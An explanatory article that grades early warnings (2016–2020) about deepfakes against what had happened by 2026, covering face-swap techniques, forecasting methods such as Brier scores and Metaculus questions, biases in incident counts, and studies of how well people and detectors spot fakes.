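# How accurate were the early warnings about deepfakes? Predictions of 2016–2020 compared with what happened

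## What people feared from synthetic video between 2016 and 2020

A deepfake is video, audio or an image that someone has made or altered with machine learning so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The word began as the username of a person who posted face-swapped pornography on the forum site Reddit in late 2017, and people soon applied it to AI forgeries of every kind. Between 2016 and 2020, lawyers, AI researchers, officials and journalists predicted that such forgeries would swing elections, enable fraud, corrupt evidence and give harassers a new tool. Their evidence was limited to some research demonstrations, a desktop program that hobbyists had built, and a comedian's impression of Barack Obama. As of December 2026, the record is long enough to check their predictions.

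A few related terms are easy to confuse. A face swap puts one person's face onto another person's body in existing footage. Reenactment keeps the original face but changes its expression or lip movements. *FaceForensics++* (Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2019), which presents a large collection of forged videos for training and testing detectors, makes the same distinction between changing a face's identity and changing its expression or movements. A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice. A cheap fake is misleading media made without AI, by slowing, cutting, relabelling or staging footage. Britt Paris and Joan Donovan popularised the term in a 2019 report for the research institute Data & Society. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of a person, real or synthetic, made or shared without that person's consent. NCII refers to a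 harm rather than a technique, so it can include both face swaps and stolen photographs.

People at the time used the word "deepfake" more loosely than this. At a workshop that produced the National Academies' *Deep Fakes* (2019), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati counted machine-written text as a deepfake too. In *Deep Fakes* (2018), the best-known legal article on the subject, the law professors Chesney and Citron used the word for all "hyper-realistic digital falsification of images, video, and audio". Yet their opening example was a picture doctored without the new technology. It appeared to show Emma González, a survivor of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, tearing up the US Constitution. In the original she was tearing up a shooting target.

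### How people made a face swap in 2018

The Reddit user's program relied on an autoencoder, a neural network whose encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and whose decoder tries to rebuild the picture from that list. To put actor A's face on performer B's body, a forger collects hundreds or thousands of pictures of each face and trains two autoencoders together, one on A and one on B. They have separate decoders but share a single encoder, a design that *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020), a survey of the field, attributes to the original Reddit network. Because the encoder is trained on both faces, it learns to capture what varies in either of them, chiefly expression, while each decoder learns one person's looks. *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021) gives the same explanation for FaceSwap, an open-source tool from 2017. If E is the encoder and D_A and D_B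 are the decoders, training pushes D_A(E(a)) towards the original picture a, and D_B(E(b)) towards the original picture b.

To make the swap, the forger feeds B's face, frame by frame, into the shared encoder and decodes the result with A's decoder. The output, D_A(E(b)), is A's face with B's expression, which software then blends into the frame. The forger had to train a new network for every pair of faces, which Rössler and colleagues found very time-consuming, and they got good results only when the face in the footage looked nearly straight at the camera. Some later tools added a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Training uses the second network's verdicts to improve the first. Much of the technical account in *Deep Fakes* is about GANs, but the network that first caused alarm was a plain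 autoencoder.

### The demonstrations that set off the alarm

The earliest of the famous demonstrations came in 2016, when a team from two German institutions and Stanford University showed a system that let an actor at a webcam control the face of someone in a YouTube video, live. It did not use deep learning and had nothing to do with pornography. *Face2Face* (Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues, 2020), a later posting of the team's 2016 paper, describes how the software fits a three-dimensional model to the target's face, tracks both people's expressions, and transfers the actor's expression to the target's model. The software then searches the target's footage for the mouth that fits best, warps it into place, and redraws the face under the original lighting. The team wanted the result to be "virtually impossible to notice", and had in mind dubbing films and matching a speaker's face to a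 translator's voice in video calls.

Voices came next, in April 2017, when a Montreal start-up called Lyrebird announced that it could copy anyone's voice from a minute of recorded speech. Older systems stored a large stock of sound fragments from one speaker and rearranged them. Lyrebird's model learned from several speakers first, so it needed far less data to copy a new voice, the company told Scientific American. Lyrebird advertised the product with a synthetic conversation among Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. *Eerie tech promises to copy anyone’s voice from just 1 minute* (The Next Web, 2017) raised the fear of a fake clip of President Trump declaring war on Canada.

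Three months later, researchers at the University of Washington released synthetic videos of Obama. Their system used a neural network to turn the sound of his speech into mouth shapes, then added those to existing video of him. The network needed 14 hours of footage to learn from, which is one reason they chose a president. According to the project's press release, the University of Washington's *Lip-syncing Obama* (2017), Obama had spoken every word in the videos on some other occasion. Steve Seitz, one of the researchers, said that they had "very consciously decided against" putting other people's words into anyone's mouth. Others left out this restriction when they retold the story. In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron describe the video as making Obama appear to say things he had not said.

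Then the technique left the laboratory. On 2 November 2017, by the account of Timothy Anderson of Stanford, someone opened a Reddit forum for pornographic videos onto which users had mapped the faces of actresses such as Gal Gadot and Maisie Williams. It soon had several thousand visitors, many of whom made videos of their own. The journalist Samantha Cole tracked down the user "deepfakes" and broke the story on 11 December in Motherboard, the technology site of the magazine Vice. The headline gives the tone: Cole (2017), in *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We’re All F**ked*, already looked past pornography to a world in which anyone could fabricate believable video of anyone. (Specialists sometimes misremembered the technology. The National Academies proceedings credit the Reddit videos to Face2Face, which works quite differently.)

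By mid-January 2018, people in the Reddit forums had built the method into a desktop program, FakeApp, that a patient amateur could run. A reporter tried it on himself for The New York Times' *Here Come the Fake Videos, Too* (2018). He gave the program 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt, and got a video that Chesney and Citron rated semi-realistic. He needed help from someone with experience to make a good one, in which he appeared as the talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel.

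The video that most people remember came out on 17 April 2018. In it, Obama appears to warn about fake news and insult Donald Trump, until the screen splits to show the comedian Jordan Peele doing the voice as an ordinary impression. Peele and Jonah Peretti, the head of the media company BuzzFeed, conceived it as a public warning. BuzzFeed News explained that a video producer pasted Peele's mouth over Obama's in Adobe After Effects, a standard editing program, replaced the jaw, and then ran FakeApp for more than 56 hours to refine the picture. By September, the clip had passed 4.8 million views, according to Fortune's *How Faking Videos Became Easy* (2018). For much of the public, the standard example of a deepfake was therefore one made partly by hand that included a reveal that it was fake.

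### Who issued the warnings

Journalists and technologists were first. In February 2018 Aviv Ovadya, a technologist who had foreseen the spread of misinformation around the 2016 US election, asked in an interview with BuzzFeed News what happens "when anyone can make it appear as if anything has happened". Longer documents followed over the next two and a half years, and most later discussion goes back to these:

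- Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, were 26 researchers from universities, think tanks and the AI company OpenAI, writing in February 2018 for policymakers and for other AI researchers. They limited themselves to technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, and treated fake video as one threat among many, alongside automated hacking and armed drones.
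- Chesney and Citron, of the law schools of the University of Texas and the University of Maryland, posted their article in July 2018 and published it in the *California Law Review* in 2019. They wrote for lawyers and legislators, and meant to cover every harm and every remedy.
- Dan Coats, then US Director of National Intelligence, presented the intelligence community's annual threat assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee in January 2019. It included a short passage on deepfakes as a likely tool of foreign influence campaigns.
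- Paul Barrett, of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, addressed a report to the social media companies in September 2019. He listed deepfake videos among the kinds of disinformation to expect in the 2020 US election.
- Jon Bateman wrote a study of deepfakes and the financial system for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, in July 2020. He worked through scenarios of harm to individuals, companies and markets.
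- Matthew Caldwell and colleagues at University College London (UCL) published a ranking of AI-enabled crimes in August 2020, from a workshop of academics, police, officials and people from industry. Fake audio and video came out as the most serious concern.

Politicians were often blunter than any of these writers. Meneses (2021), in *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections*, collected their statements, including Senator Marco Rubio's comparison of a realistic fake video with aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons. Vinh Nguyen of the National Security Agency told the National Academies workshop that the Senate Intelligence Committee had asked his team what threat deepfakes posed and what could be done about them, largely because the 2020 election was coming.

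According to Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, researchers by 2020 took it for granted that the threat to defend against was a face-swapped or talking-head video of somebody famous. She traces this assumption to two sources that reinforced each other between 2017 and 2019. Computer scientists built test sets such as FaceForensics++, which defined a deepfake as a manipulated video of a face. Legal writers, above all Chesney and Citron, used scenarios about public figures to explain why such videos mattered.

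Some people doubted these warnings, though Meneses judges that they were clearly in the minority. Nisos, a security firm that had studied the underground market for synthetic media, wrote in 2019 that it did not expect widespread use of deepfakes in disinformation campaigns in the near term, including the 2020 election. The journalist Russell Brandom argued the same year that platforms' automated filters were likely to flag a doctored video but would not flag ordinary editing or plain lies, so propagandists had little reason to risk using deepfakes. Tim Hwang, writing in 2020 for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued that even sophisticated actors are constrained by the time it takes to train a model, the need for suitable footage of the target, and the wish to avoid having the result traced back to them. Paris and Donovan were partly doubters too, since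 they stressed how much damage people could already do with cheap fakes. These doubts were mostly about political disinformation, so someone could accept all of them and still expect a great deal of fraud or sexual abuse.

### The four harms

The warnings ranged widely, from blackmail to war, but most of what people feared falls under elections, fraud, harassment and evidence.

Writers described nearly the same election scenario, in which someone releases a fake video of a candidate too close to the vote for anyone to correct it. *Deep Fakes* describes an inflammatory statement that appears the day before polling, and Brundage and colleagues describe politicians saying "appalling (fake) things".

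Fraud got less attention from the press. Brundage and colleagues expected attackers to use speech synthesis to impersonate people their victims trusted. Jay Stokes of Microsoft Research said at the National Academies workshop that criminals might use fake audio to talk their way into a company's network, or forge a recording of a chief executive to move the share price or disrupt a merger.

Harassment was already happening. Stokes described how strangers had turned Facebook photos of an Australian woman, who was not a public figure, into sexual deepfakes and circulated them with her personal details. She had almost no legal recourse, and when she persuaded some internet services to take the material down, the harassment got worse. This category includes all synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), as well as fakes made to humiliate or discredit a private person.

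People feared that a court, a newsroom or a war-crimes investigator might accept a forged recording as evidence, or might lose the use of a real one because the person it incriminates calls it a forgery. Brundage and colleagues raised both possibilities in early 2018, while noting that authentication still had an advantage over forgery. Because the public knows that fakes exist, a person can benefit by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. Chesney and Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend, a term still in use.

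## How to grade a warning after the fact

To check a forecast against what happened, a reader needs the forecaster to have given an event, a size, a horizon (the date or period by which the event will happen) and a probability. A meteorologist who gives a 70% chance of more than ten millimetres of rain in Leeds tomorrow has supplied all four. The people who warned about deepfakes between 2016 and 2020 usually left out at least two.

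The warnings that Meneses collected are hard to grade because they leave out details such as a date, a probability or a way to measure the outcome. Danielle Citron told a journalist that deepfakes "could undermine the democratic process by tipping an election". Tipping an election is a definite and large event, but she gave no date, and "could" fits any probability above zero. Senator Ben Sasse said that the technology could "destroy human lives" and "roil financial markets". He also gave no date or definite probability, and he didn't say how many lives it could destroy or how far markets could fall. The writer Nina Schick was more specific about timing. She believed that the "corrupt information ecosystem" would matter more in the 2020 election than it had in 2016, but it is hard to know how to measure whether it did.

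Chesney and Citron went further, writing that well-timed fakes are "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later", a sentence Meneses also quotes. "Bound to" is about as close as any of these people came to stating a probability. But the prediction has no deadline, so it can never be proven wrong. If no deepfake has tipped an election by 2026, or by 2060, a defender can reply that one eventually will. Experts gave a journalist this kind of reply. In Last Word on Nothing's *Waiting for deepfakes*, the journalist recalls asking them why one feared episode after another had fizzled. They answered that the tools were still too complicated for the average wrongdoer, and that once this changed, "just you wait".

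Sceptics' predictions could be just as hard to test as the warnings. The security firm Nisos's forecast about the 2020 election gave an event, a rough size and a date, but no number. But Tim Hwang, in Undark's *How Worried Should We Be About Deepfakes* (2018), suggested that deepfakes "may never pose a significant threat", which no event could refute.

### The harm chain

A predicted harm normally needs six steps, which together make up the harm chain:

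1. Capability: somebody can make a fake that is good enough for the purpose.
2. Access: the would-be offender can get hold of the tool, the footage and the skill.
3. Adoption: offenders choose the method over the ones they already have.
4. Delivery: the fake reaches the people it is meant to deceive or hurt.
5. Belief: they take it for real.
6. Consequence: a vote changes, money moves, or some other damage follows.

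A forecaster who is fairly confident about every step may still have little reason to expect the harm. If each of the six steps has a probability of 0.8, given that the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole chain is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. At 0.9 a step, it is about 0.53. The demonstrations of 2016–2018 were good evidence about capability, and FakeApp was good evidence about access, but they were much weaker evidence about the other four steps. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) describes a line of security research that still predicts misuse from what the tools can do, and argues that social conditions determine whether anyone misuses them.

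Grading the steps separately shows where a warning went wrong and keeps evidence about one step from being mistaken for evidence about another. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes this point about detectors. Researchers usually test whether a detector correctly labels a clip as real or synthetic, but a live scam succeeds if the target does what the attacker wants before somebody intervenes. An employee might pay despite partly doubting the voice on the phone, or believe it completely and have the payment stopped by a bank's routine check.

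Some harms can occur without anyone believing a fake. A forecast of sexual abuse can come true even if every viewer knows that a nude is fake, because the image can still humiliate the person it depicts. A politician needs no fake to claim the liar's dividend, which means dismissing a real recording as fake.

### Five grades

- Borne out: the event happened at roughly the predicted size and within the horizon.
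- Borne out late: it happened after the horizon, but by December 2026.
- Borne out in another form: a harm of the same kind arrived, but by a different technique or route, or to different victims.
- Not borne out by December 2026: the event would have left a trace in the record, and the record has none.
- Cannot be graded: the wording rules out failure, or the evidence is too poor to decide.

"Borne out in another form" is the easiest grade to abuse, because every warning would earn it if any harm from any deepfake counted. When sceptics described deepfakes as a danger that had failed to appear, a reply published by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society argued that the damage had been there all along and had fallen mostly on women. That is a good defence of people who had warned about sexual abuse, but it doesn't support a forecast that a fake video would decide an election.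 For this grade, the harm that occurred must be the kind the forecaster had in mind, such as deceived voters, stolen money, a humiliated person or a corrupted record.

Grading a warning also requires a deadline. Brundage and colleagues limited themselves to five years, which ended in February 2023. If a warning concerned a particular election, the deadline is that election. A warning with no date of any kind cannot strictly be graded. A grader can still check whether the event had happened by December 2026, as long as it is clear that the grader, not the writer, chose that date.

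Sometimes a grader should decline to give a verdict. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) recommends that analysts abstain when experts' plausible range for a harm spans more than two orders of magnitude, and that they report the abstention as a finding.

A wrong forecast can overshoot, meaning the harm was smaller or came later than predicted, or undershoot, meaning it was larger or came sooner. The same five grades apply to sceptics, who are more likely to undershoot.

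### The wager of June 2018

One prediction from the period has nearly everything needed to grade it, because two people bet on it. In June 2018 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and Tim Hwang, who then directed an initiative on AI ethics at Harvard and MIT, bet on whether a political deepfake would cause a scandal. Crootof bet yes and Hwang bet no. According to *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018), "yes" required a deepfake about a political candidate to pass 2 million views before anyone debunked it, by the end of 2018. The yes camp stood to win Manhattan cocktails and the no camp tiki drinks.

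So the warning specified an event, a size and a time frame, but no probability. The event was ambiguous in one respect, because the headline on that report refers to the US midterm elections, while the text mentions only "a political candidate", which could mean a candidate anywhere in the world.

No such video appeared. Hwang wrote in Undark on 13 December that the technology had not appeared in the midterms. He was a party to the bet, and 18 days remained, but the forecasting site Metaculus, which had asked its users almost the same question, also settled on No. Hwang therefore won on the narrow reading of the bet. The evidence for the wider reading is thinner because both sources concern the United States. However, Meneses lists foreign cases from the run-up to 2020, and none from 2018 would have qualified, so Hwang almost certainly won on that reading too.

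The terms of the bet were well drawn because they required more than a high view count. The Obama video with Jordan Peele's voice, a public service announcement, drew more than twice the required views that year. Crootof would have won a bet on views alone, but Obama was not running for office, and the video itself revealed that it was fake.

The bet covered the harm chain up to delivery and partly covered belief, since a video that nobody has yet debunked may be fooling people. It did not cover consequence, because two million people could have watched a fake, believed it and still voted as they had planned. Crootof's side lost when the year ended. Whether the underlying prediction was "borne out late" or "not borne out by December 2026" depends on what happened in later elections.

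### Scoring a probability

Had the two bettors stated probabilities, the usual way to compare them would be the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

(p − o)²

A lower score is better. Suppose Crootof had given the video a probability of 0.8 and Hwang had given it 0.1. These numbers are illustrative; neither of them stated a probability. The video did not appear, so Crootof would score (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 and Hwang would score (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. If it had appeared, Crootof would have scored 0.04 and Hwang would have scored 0.81. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

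Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecaster who states p can expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. With a true chance of 0.2, stating 0.2 gives an expected score of 0.16, rounding down to 0 gives 0.20, and stating 0.8 gives 0.52.

The score from one forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's judgement. Events with a probability of 0.8 fail to happen a fifth of the time, so even a good forecaster will sometimes score badly. Scores become informative over dozens of forecasts, and nobody who issued the famous warnings published dozens of numerical probabilities.

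### What forecasting crowds expected

Some less famous people did give probabilities, including users of Metaculus, which collects their forecasts and combines them. Metaculus' *FAQ* explains that this differs from a prediction market, where people buy and sell shares in an outcome.

The Metaculus question *Will a "Deepfake" video about a national U.S. political candidate* was the closest to the wager. It concerned candidates running in 2018 and used the same threshold of 2 million views. The 81 forecasters put the probability at 20%. The question resolved No, giving the forecast a Brier score of 0.04. This is the best available record of what attentive people expected, and it suggests they thought Hwang's side was likely, but far from certain, to win.

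Later questions had mixed results. In December 2022 Metaculus opened *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage* (2022), about whether such an attempt would reach the front page of a major news source. The 211 forecasters gave it a 75% chance, and it resolved Yes, for a score of 0.0625. The event is much vaguer than the one in the wager, since "real damage" and "major" are open to argument and front-page coverage depends on editors' interest as well as on harm.

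The third is Metaculus' *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* (2023), about whether a politician in a G20 country would blame a deepfake for a defeat before 2025. It resolved No with the crowd at 1%, which gives an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0001. That score overstates the forecasters' skill, because by the end of 2024 they knew hardly any time was left. Metaculus also publishes a baseline score, averaged over a question's whole life, on which a constant forecast of 50% earns zero. The crowd scored −51.7, so for part of that time it must have thought such a claim more likely than not.

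On Manifold, where people trade with play money, users bet on whether a deepfake of a White House official would lead to a military incident involving US troops by 7 October 2025. That question, *Will a deepfake impersonating a White House official*, resolved No. *Will there be a major deepfake scandal*, about the 2024 presidential campaign, was unusually specific about size. The fake had to be aimed at influencing the election, reach at least 100,000 voters, and still be believed by many people after a conclusive debunking. At one point traders put the chance at 26%. One of them noted that the robocalls imitating Joe Biden before the New Hampshire primary had reached an estimated 25,000 voters at most, a quarter of the number required.

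Even a carefully worded question can be graded accurately only if someone looks for the answer. Another Manifold question was whether one party would use fabricated audio against its opponent in 2024. When it was time to resolve it, a trader leaned toward No "by default" and asked whether anyone knew of a case that might count. That is a sensible way to close a market, but a default No is good evidence that no case occurred only if people searched thoroughly.

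### How graders go wrong

Knowing the outcome distorts judgement of the forecast. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of several endings had been. People he had told how the war ended rated that ending as more likely than people he had not told, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. He and Ruth Beyth also found that people misremember their own earlier predictions in the direction of what happened. This is hindsight bias, and it works against both camps here. By late 2026 it may seem obvious that propagandists in 2020 did not need deepfakes, or that scammers would adopt voice cloning. A probability written down beforehand, such as the 20% from 2018, partly guards against this bias.

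Vague wording makes the bias worse, because readers can decide after the event what it meant. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent decades scoring experts' political forecasts, gives an example from 1951, when American intelligence analysts agreed to write that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Tetlock also found that experts whose predictions failed often said they had been wrong only about the timing.

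The choice of warnings also affects the grade. Meneses was looking for evidence of alarm, so his list is full of alarming sentences, and anyone who graded only those would mostly be grading politicians' public remarks. Selection can also favour sceptics. The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven’t Destroyed Democracy—Yet* (2024) cites Hwang's wager as an expression of doubt that events had supported. The article was about elections, so there was no reason for it to include people who had doubted that deepfakes would matter for fraud. It is fairer to grade the long documents of the period in full, including the predictions that nobody quotes.

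Those documents contain many scenarios, and readers easily mistake a scenario for a forecast. "Imagine a deep fake video, released the day before an election", write Chesney and Citron in *Deep Fakes*. That sentence describes what a harm would look like and makes no claim that it will occur. Just before it, though, they write that the situation "is about to get much worse", which is a forecast, if a vague one. A grader should hold them to the second statement and not the first. Improbable scenarios can still justify precautions. In August 2023 the US Federal Election Commission opened public comment on a proposal against deceptive deepfakes in campaign advertising. McKenzie (2023), in *Is That Real?*, presents this as a response to a real possibility, which is a much lower bar than a probable event. (A warning may also help to prevent what it describes, as Meneses argues happened in 2020.)

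The last difficulty is that incident counts don't reliably show whether a harm grew. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, a raw count combines how much people use a technology, how often its use does harm, and how often anyone reports the harm. If use triples and the reporting rate doubles, the count rises sixfold even though each use is no more dangerous. Only the tripling matters when grading a prediction about total harm. A single entry may also represent one victim or hundreds.

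*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the reliability of incident counts from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news stories. It compares the database's counts for self-driving cars with the reports that California requires companies to file for every collision during testing. The two series were only weakly correlated (0.123). When the researchers sorted each month into phases such as "rare" or "rapid expansion", the two sources agreed 15.3% of the time, against 9.7% by chance.

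No such mandatory record exists for deepfakes. The same database holds 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025, and the monthly count stayed near zero until a surge in 2023. When Abraham and colleagues adjusted for media attention and for the availability of tools, the break in the trend moved back to March 2022. They estimated availability from the popularity of deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub, which is a rough proxy, so neither date is secure. They also describe how quickly a loose claim can come to be reported as research. A post on the database's own blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

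The biases inflate the counts of some harms and reduce the counts of others. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that entries in the database come almost exclusively from English-language media, and that one prolific contributor may supply many of the reports on a given incident. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) suggests that sensational cases such as deepfake impersonations may be over-reported. According to *Generative Propaganda*, election trackers also inflate their totals, because people define "deepfake" so differently that harmless and consensual uses are counted alongside malicious ones. Private victims tend to be undercounted. Raza points out that many fraud victims never complain to the FBI, and that in earlier years the bureau included voice-clone fraud in its total for business email scams instead of reporting it separately. The record therefore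 probably exaggerates the harms to famous people and elections, which the early warnings emphasized, relative to fraud and sexual abuse.

For this reason, Raza uses these sources only to support the general claim that observed harm is concentrated in sexual imagery, voice-clone scams and fakes passed around among peers. This evidence can support a grade of "borne out" for a prediction that voice clones would become a common tool of fraud, but it can't establish whether such fraud doubled or tripled in a particular year.

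## How fast fakes became convincing, cheap and hard to detect

Capability and access, the first two steps of the harm chain, are easier to grade than the rest, because researchers can play a fake to a few hundred people and count how many it fools. Every warning about elections, fraud, harassment or evidence assumed something about how good fakes would get and how soon. Several people put their predictions in writing, and some gave dates.

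Brundage and colleagues, whose five-year window ran to February 2023, saw "no obvious reason" why synthetic speech could not become indistinguishable from genuine recordings, unless someone designed special authentication measures. They were claiming that this was possible, which is weaker than predicting it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, made a firmer prediction. Its report *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, published in July 2018, describes the forgeries of the day as "noticeably wrong even to untrained individuals" but "likely less than five years away" from fooling them. "Likely" implies at least a better than even chance that this would happen by July 2023.

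Hao Li, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California who made deepfakes himself, predicted the shortest wait. On 20 September 2019 he told the television channel CNBC that "perfectly real" fake videos were six to 12 months away, as Business Insider reported. USC ICT's *Half A Year to a Year Away From 'Perfectly Real' Deepfakes* (2019), a notice from an institute at his university, gives the same timing. Li had previously expected it to take a few years, and said that one reason he had changed his mind was Zao, a new Chinese face-swapping app. In WBUR's *Perfect Deepfake Tech Could Arrive Sooner Than Expected* (2019) he explained what he meant by perfect: "The best possible algorithm will not be able to distinguish". He was therefore predicting that fakes would fool software as well as people by about October 2020.

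In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron quote Hany Farid, a specialist in detecting doctored images, who thought the world was "decades away" from forensic technology that could conclusively tell a real video from a fake. They also wrote that the capacity to make deepfakes was "sure to diffuse rapidly no matter what efforts are made to safeguard it".

### From thousands of photographs to one

The New York Times reporter who tried FakeApp in early 2018 gave it nearly 2,900 photographs, but by the end of August 2019 Zao needed only one. Li told WBUR that Zao's results were "very, very convincing", though users could only put their faces into film and television clips that the app's makers had chosen, which limited what a forger could do with it.

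Later tools removed that limit. *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (Richings, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025) used DeepSpeak, a collection of real and fake webcam videos that its makers update as new tools appear. The April 2025 version includes "avatar" deepfakes, which animate a single still picture and were absent from the previous year's version.

Cloning a voice takes similarly little material. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 people with the commercial service ElevenLabs, using only each speaker's answers to two short prompts. ElevenLabs offered instant cloning from $5 a month. The man who made the fake Joe Biden message for New Hampshire voters in January 2024 used the same service and charged $150. By June 2026, Farid was telling students that a criminal with no technical skill could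 impersonate anyone online with one photograph and ten seconds of audio, according to a New York Times profile of him partly reprinted in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Fake?* (2026).

Computing time fell as well. FakeApp needed more than 56 hours of processing for the Obama video with Jordan Peele's voice. LTX-Video, a recent generator from Lightricks, makes five seconds of video in two seconds on a single data-centre chip, according to *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025). The comparison is loose, because FakeApp was refining one man's face, while LTX-Video's figure is for modest-resolution clips of any subject.

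Chesney and Citron gave no deadline for the spread of the tools, so their prediction can't be strictly graded. But what they described had clearly happened by December 2026 and, judging by Zao, was under way about a year after they posted their article. Their reasoning has proved less accurate. They argued that nobody could control a chokepoint because deepfakes depend on knowledge rather than scarce physical goods. That is true of small models run at home, but most of the strongest video generators belong to companies that keep them on their own servers, where they can refuse a request or, as Google does with its Veo 3 model, add a hidden watermark.

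A forger who avoids those controls by using an open-source generator still gets somewhat less realistic video. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that human reviewers recognised 68.6% of clips from open-source generators as fake, but only 52.9% of clips from closed ones. Forgers can also sometimes get past the controls, as happened with the Biden message. Richings and colleagues add that watermarks work only if nearly every developer adopts them, which they consider unrealistic.

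Sceptics were less accurate about how accessible the technology would become. Two of the obstacles Tim Hwang pointed to in 2020, training time and the need for suitable footage, had mostly gone by 2025.

### Whether people can tell

Researchers usually test realism by showing people a mix of real and fake clips and asking which is which. Someone who guesses will be right half the time.

Two meta-analyses pool the older experiments. *As good as chance* combines 56 papers, found in searches up to October 2024, with 86,155 participants. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) combines 36 studies of still faces.

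More recent experiments have used newer fakes. Sarfraz and colleagues showed people 18 real and 18 fake silent clips of landscapes, historical scenes and film-like scenes. Liang and colleagues gave nine generators the first frame of real footage of wars, disasters and other crises, had them continue the scene, and asked reviewers to judge the results. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) describes an online listening game with fake voices from 138 systems. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 50 listeners heard 40 real voices and a clone of each.

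| Medium | Source | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | *As good as chance* | 18 pooled results | 53% correct |
| Still faces | Stockner and colleagues | 13,197 | 56% correct |
| Video | *As good as chance* | 26 pooled results | 57% correct |
| Video scenes | Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | 60% correct overall; 43% on text-to-video clips |
| Crisis footage | Liang and colleagues | Five reviewers | Spotted 69% of open-source fakes, 53% of closed-source fakes |
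| Voices | *As good as chance* | 8 pooled results | 62% correct |
| Voices | Müller and Choong | 1,768 | Spotted 71% of fakes; recognised 64% of real clips |
| Voice clones | Barrington and colleagues | 300 | Spotted 61% of fakes; recognised 67% of real clips |
| Voice clones | Lavan and colleagues | 50 | Called 58% of clones and 62% of real voices human |

The pooled averages are imprecise. *As good as chance* reports confidence intervals that include 50% for every medium, and the interval for audio runs from 38% to 83%, so the results depend heavily on which fakes the experimenters chose. Stockner and colleagues found that people beat chance on faces, but their 56% accuracy is too low to rely on.

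For video, reviewers did worst on clips from the latest commercial generators, identifying only 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0 and 45.1% of those from Kling as fake. However, a fabricated flood or street battle isn't a deepfake of a real person, and known people giving speeches seem to have been harder to fake, at least with earlier tools. Barrington and colleagues cite a large study in which people told real political speeches from fabricated ones at least 80% of the time.

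Average detection rates for fake voices obscure a similar split. Müller and Choong's listeners caught about 75% of fakes from older kinds of system but 61.3% of those from commercial services, which criminals would be likely to use. Their game favoured systems that fooled people, which lowers the average, and told players the answer after each round, which probably raises it. Lavan and colleagues, whose only fakes were clones, found that listeners could not reliably tell them from real voices. However, the researchers had removed breaths and background noise from both, which may remove more useful cues from real voices than from clones.

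A scam victim must instead judge whether the caller is the person they know. Barrington and colleagues tested something close to this by playing a real voice, followed by another recording of the same person, a clone of that person's voice, or a different person who sounded similar. Listeners judged the clone to be the same speaker about 80% of the time, but rarely made that mistake with the similar-sounding person. The voices were unfamiliar to the listeners, so the result may not apply to a parent listening to their child.

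On this evidence, CNAS's forecast came true for audio fakes. In a 2021 study that Müller and Choong use as their baseline, 472 people were already missing 27% of fakes from systems dating from 2019 or earlier. The forecast also came true for visual fakes, though the date is less certain because the pooled studies run past July 2023 and "fool" could mean one viewer in ten or nine in ten. Brundage and colleagues' remark about voices, if it counts as a forecast at all, came true late. Lavan and colleagues collected their data in October 2024, about 20 months after the five-year window closed.

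Between Müller and Choong's two studies, listeners' ability to catch fakes barely changed (72.9% in 2021, 71.2% in the later study), but the share of genuine clips they accepted fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong attribute this drop to growing distrust of recordings in general. Some of it may instead come from a change in the test material, since at least some of the genuine clips came from collections that did not exist in 2021. Lavan and colleagues also found that listeners judged 81% of human recordings to be human when the fakes in the test were clumsy, but only 62% of the same recordings when the fakes were good clones. So listeners may be reacting to better fakes in the experiment, without having become more suspicious in daily life.

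### Whether software can tell

Facebook and its partners ran the first big public test, the Deepfake Detection Challenge, from December 2019 to the spring of 2020, with more than 2,000 entrants. The best model was about 83% accurate on the public test set, but the winner was 65% accurate on clips the organisers had kept private. In a later experiment with 15,016 people, cited by Müller and Choong, ordinary viewers did about as well as the detection models.

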